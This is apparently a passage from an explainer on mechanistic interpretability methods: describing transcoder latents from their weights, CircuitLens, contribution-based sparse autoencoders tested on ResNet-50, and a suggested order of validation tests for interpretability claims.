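1. Multiply the latent's input direction by the embedding matrix to get a score for every token, and keep only the extreme scores. For GPT-2, these are more than four standard deviations from the mean.
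2. Find earlier latents with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their descriptions.
3. Run the model on the candidate tokens, and keep those that activate the latent.

The first two steps don't rely on a dataset or a language model's guess. The third removes connections that exist in the weights but have no effect in practice. For latents that respond to particular tokens, the descriptions were as good as or better than those from existing methods.

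This is not enough for latents that depend on context, so the same study adds CircuitLens. For each text that activates a latent, CircuitLens traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention heads and hides the others. It then groups texts in which similar parts contributed, and a language model describes each group separately. This can separate two causes of activations that look the same.

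Both methods still depend on the transcoder. If it has memorised a passage that the model handles normally, the memorising latent's weights and activations may well agree. The forward pass only tests whether a description fits the latent, so a separate intervention on the model is needed to test whether the latent matches what the model does.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, change what the SAE learns from. In place of activations, it receives each neuron's contribution to the output. A simple estimate of the contribution is

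h_j · ∂y/∂h_j

In the two-network example above, an input of −3 gives h = (0, 3) in both networks. But the contributions are (0, 3) in the network that computes |x| and (0, −3) in the one that computes x, so the SAE can now distinguish them. For their main results, Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients instead.

The method was tested on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs. The SAE grouped channels (neurons repeated across the image) that contributed together. These groups matched the image classes more closely than groups based on activations, especially in the middle layers. Disrupting a class also required removing fewer channels when they were chosen from these groups rather than the activation-based ones. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on "black widow" and left other classes mostly unaffected.

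This comparison favours contributions, because the test measures effects on the output and the method was trained on estimates of those effects. It is still a useful answer to part of Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument, since structure that doesn't affect the output has no contribution. But a contribution to the output doesn't show which later layers it passed through, so a group of channels doesn't yet explain the steps of the computation.

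### An order for the tests

It makes sense to run cheap tests that can eliminate many candidates first, and then tests that use information the earlier ones did not:

1. Search for candidates with neurons, an existing dictionary or simple patching, and treat the results as guesses.
2. Repeat the search on a randomised network and from another random start. Discount findings that the random network also produces, and look for what the two runs have in common, even if they divide it differently.
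3. Write down the claim, the inputs it covers, at least one rival and a result that would count against it.
4. Use the weights to predict what will happen on inputs that played no part in the search, and then run the network on them.
5. Intervene on the proposed parts and on everything outside them, in both directions and with activations of normal size.
6. Search for combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts whose removal breaks the explanation.
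7. If the network is small enough, derive its accuracy or error rate from the explanation, or prove a bound.

The order can change when a test takes unusually little work. On ARC's smallest networks, for example, reading the weights takes less work than training a dictionary. The investigation can also continue after a failure at the fifth or sixth step, because the failure may show that the account left out a backup mechanism. The corrected account then needs to be tested with new prompts and new interventions, since the old ones were used to correct it.
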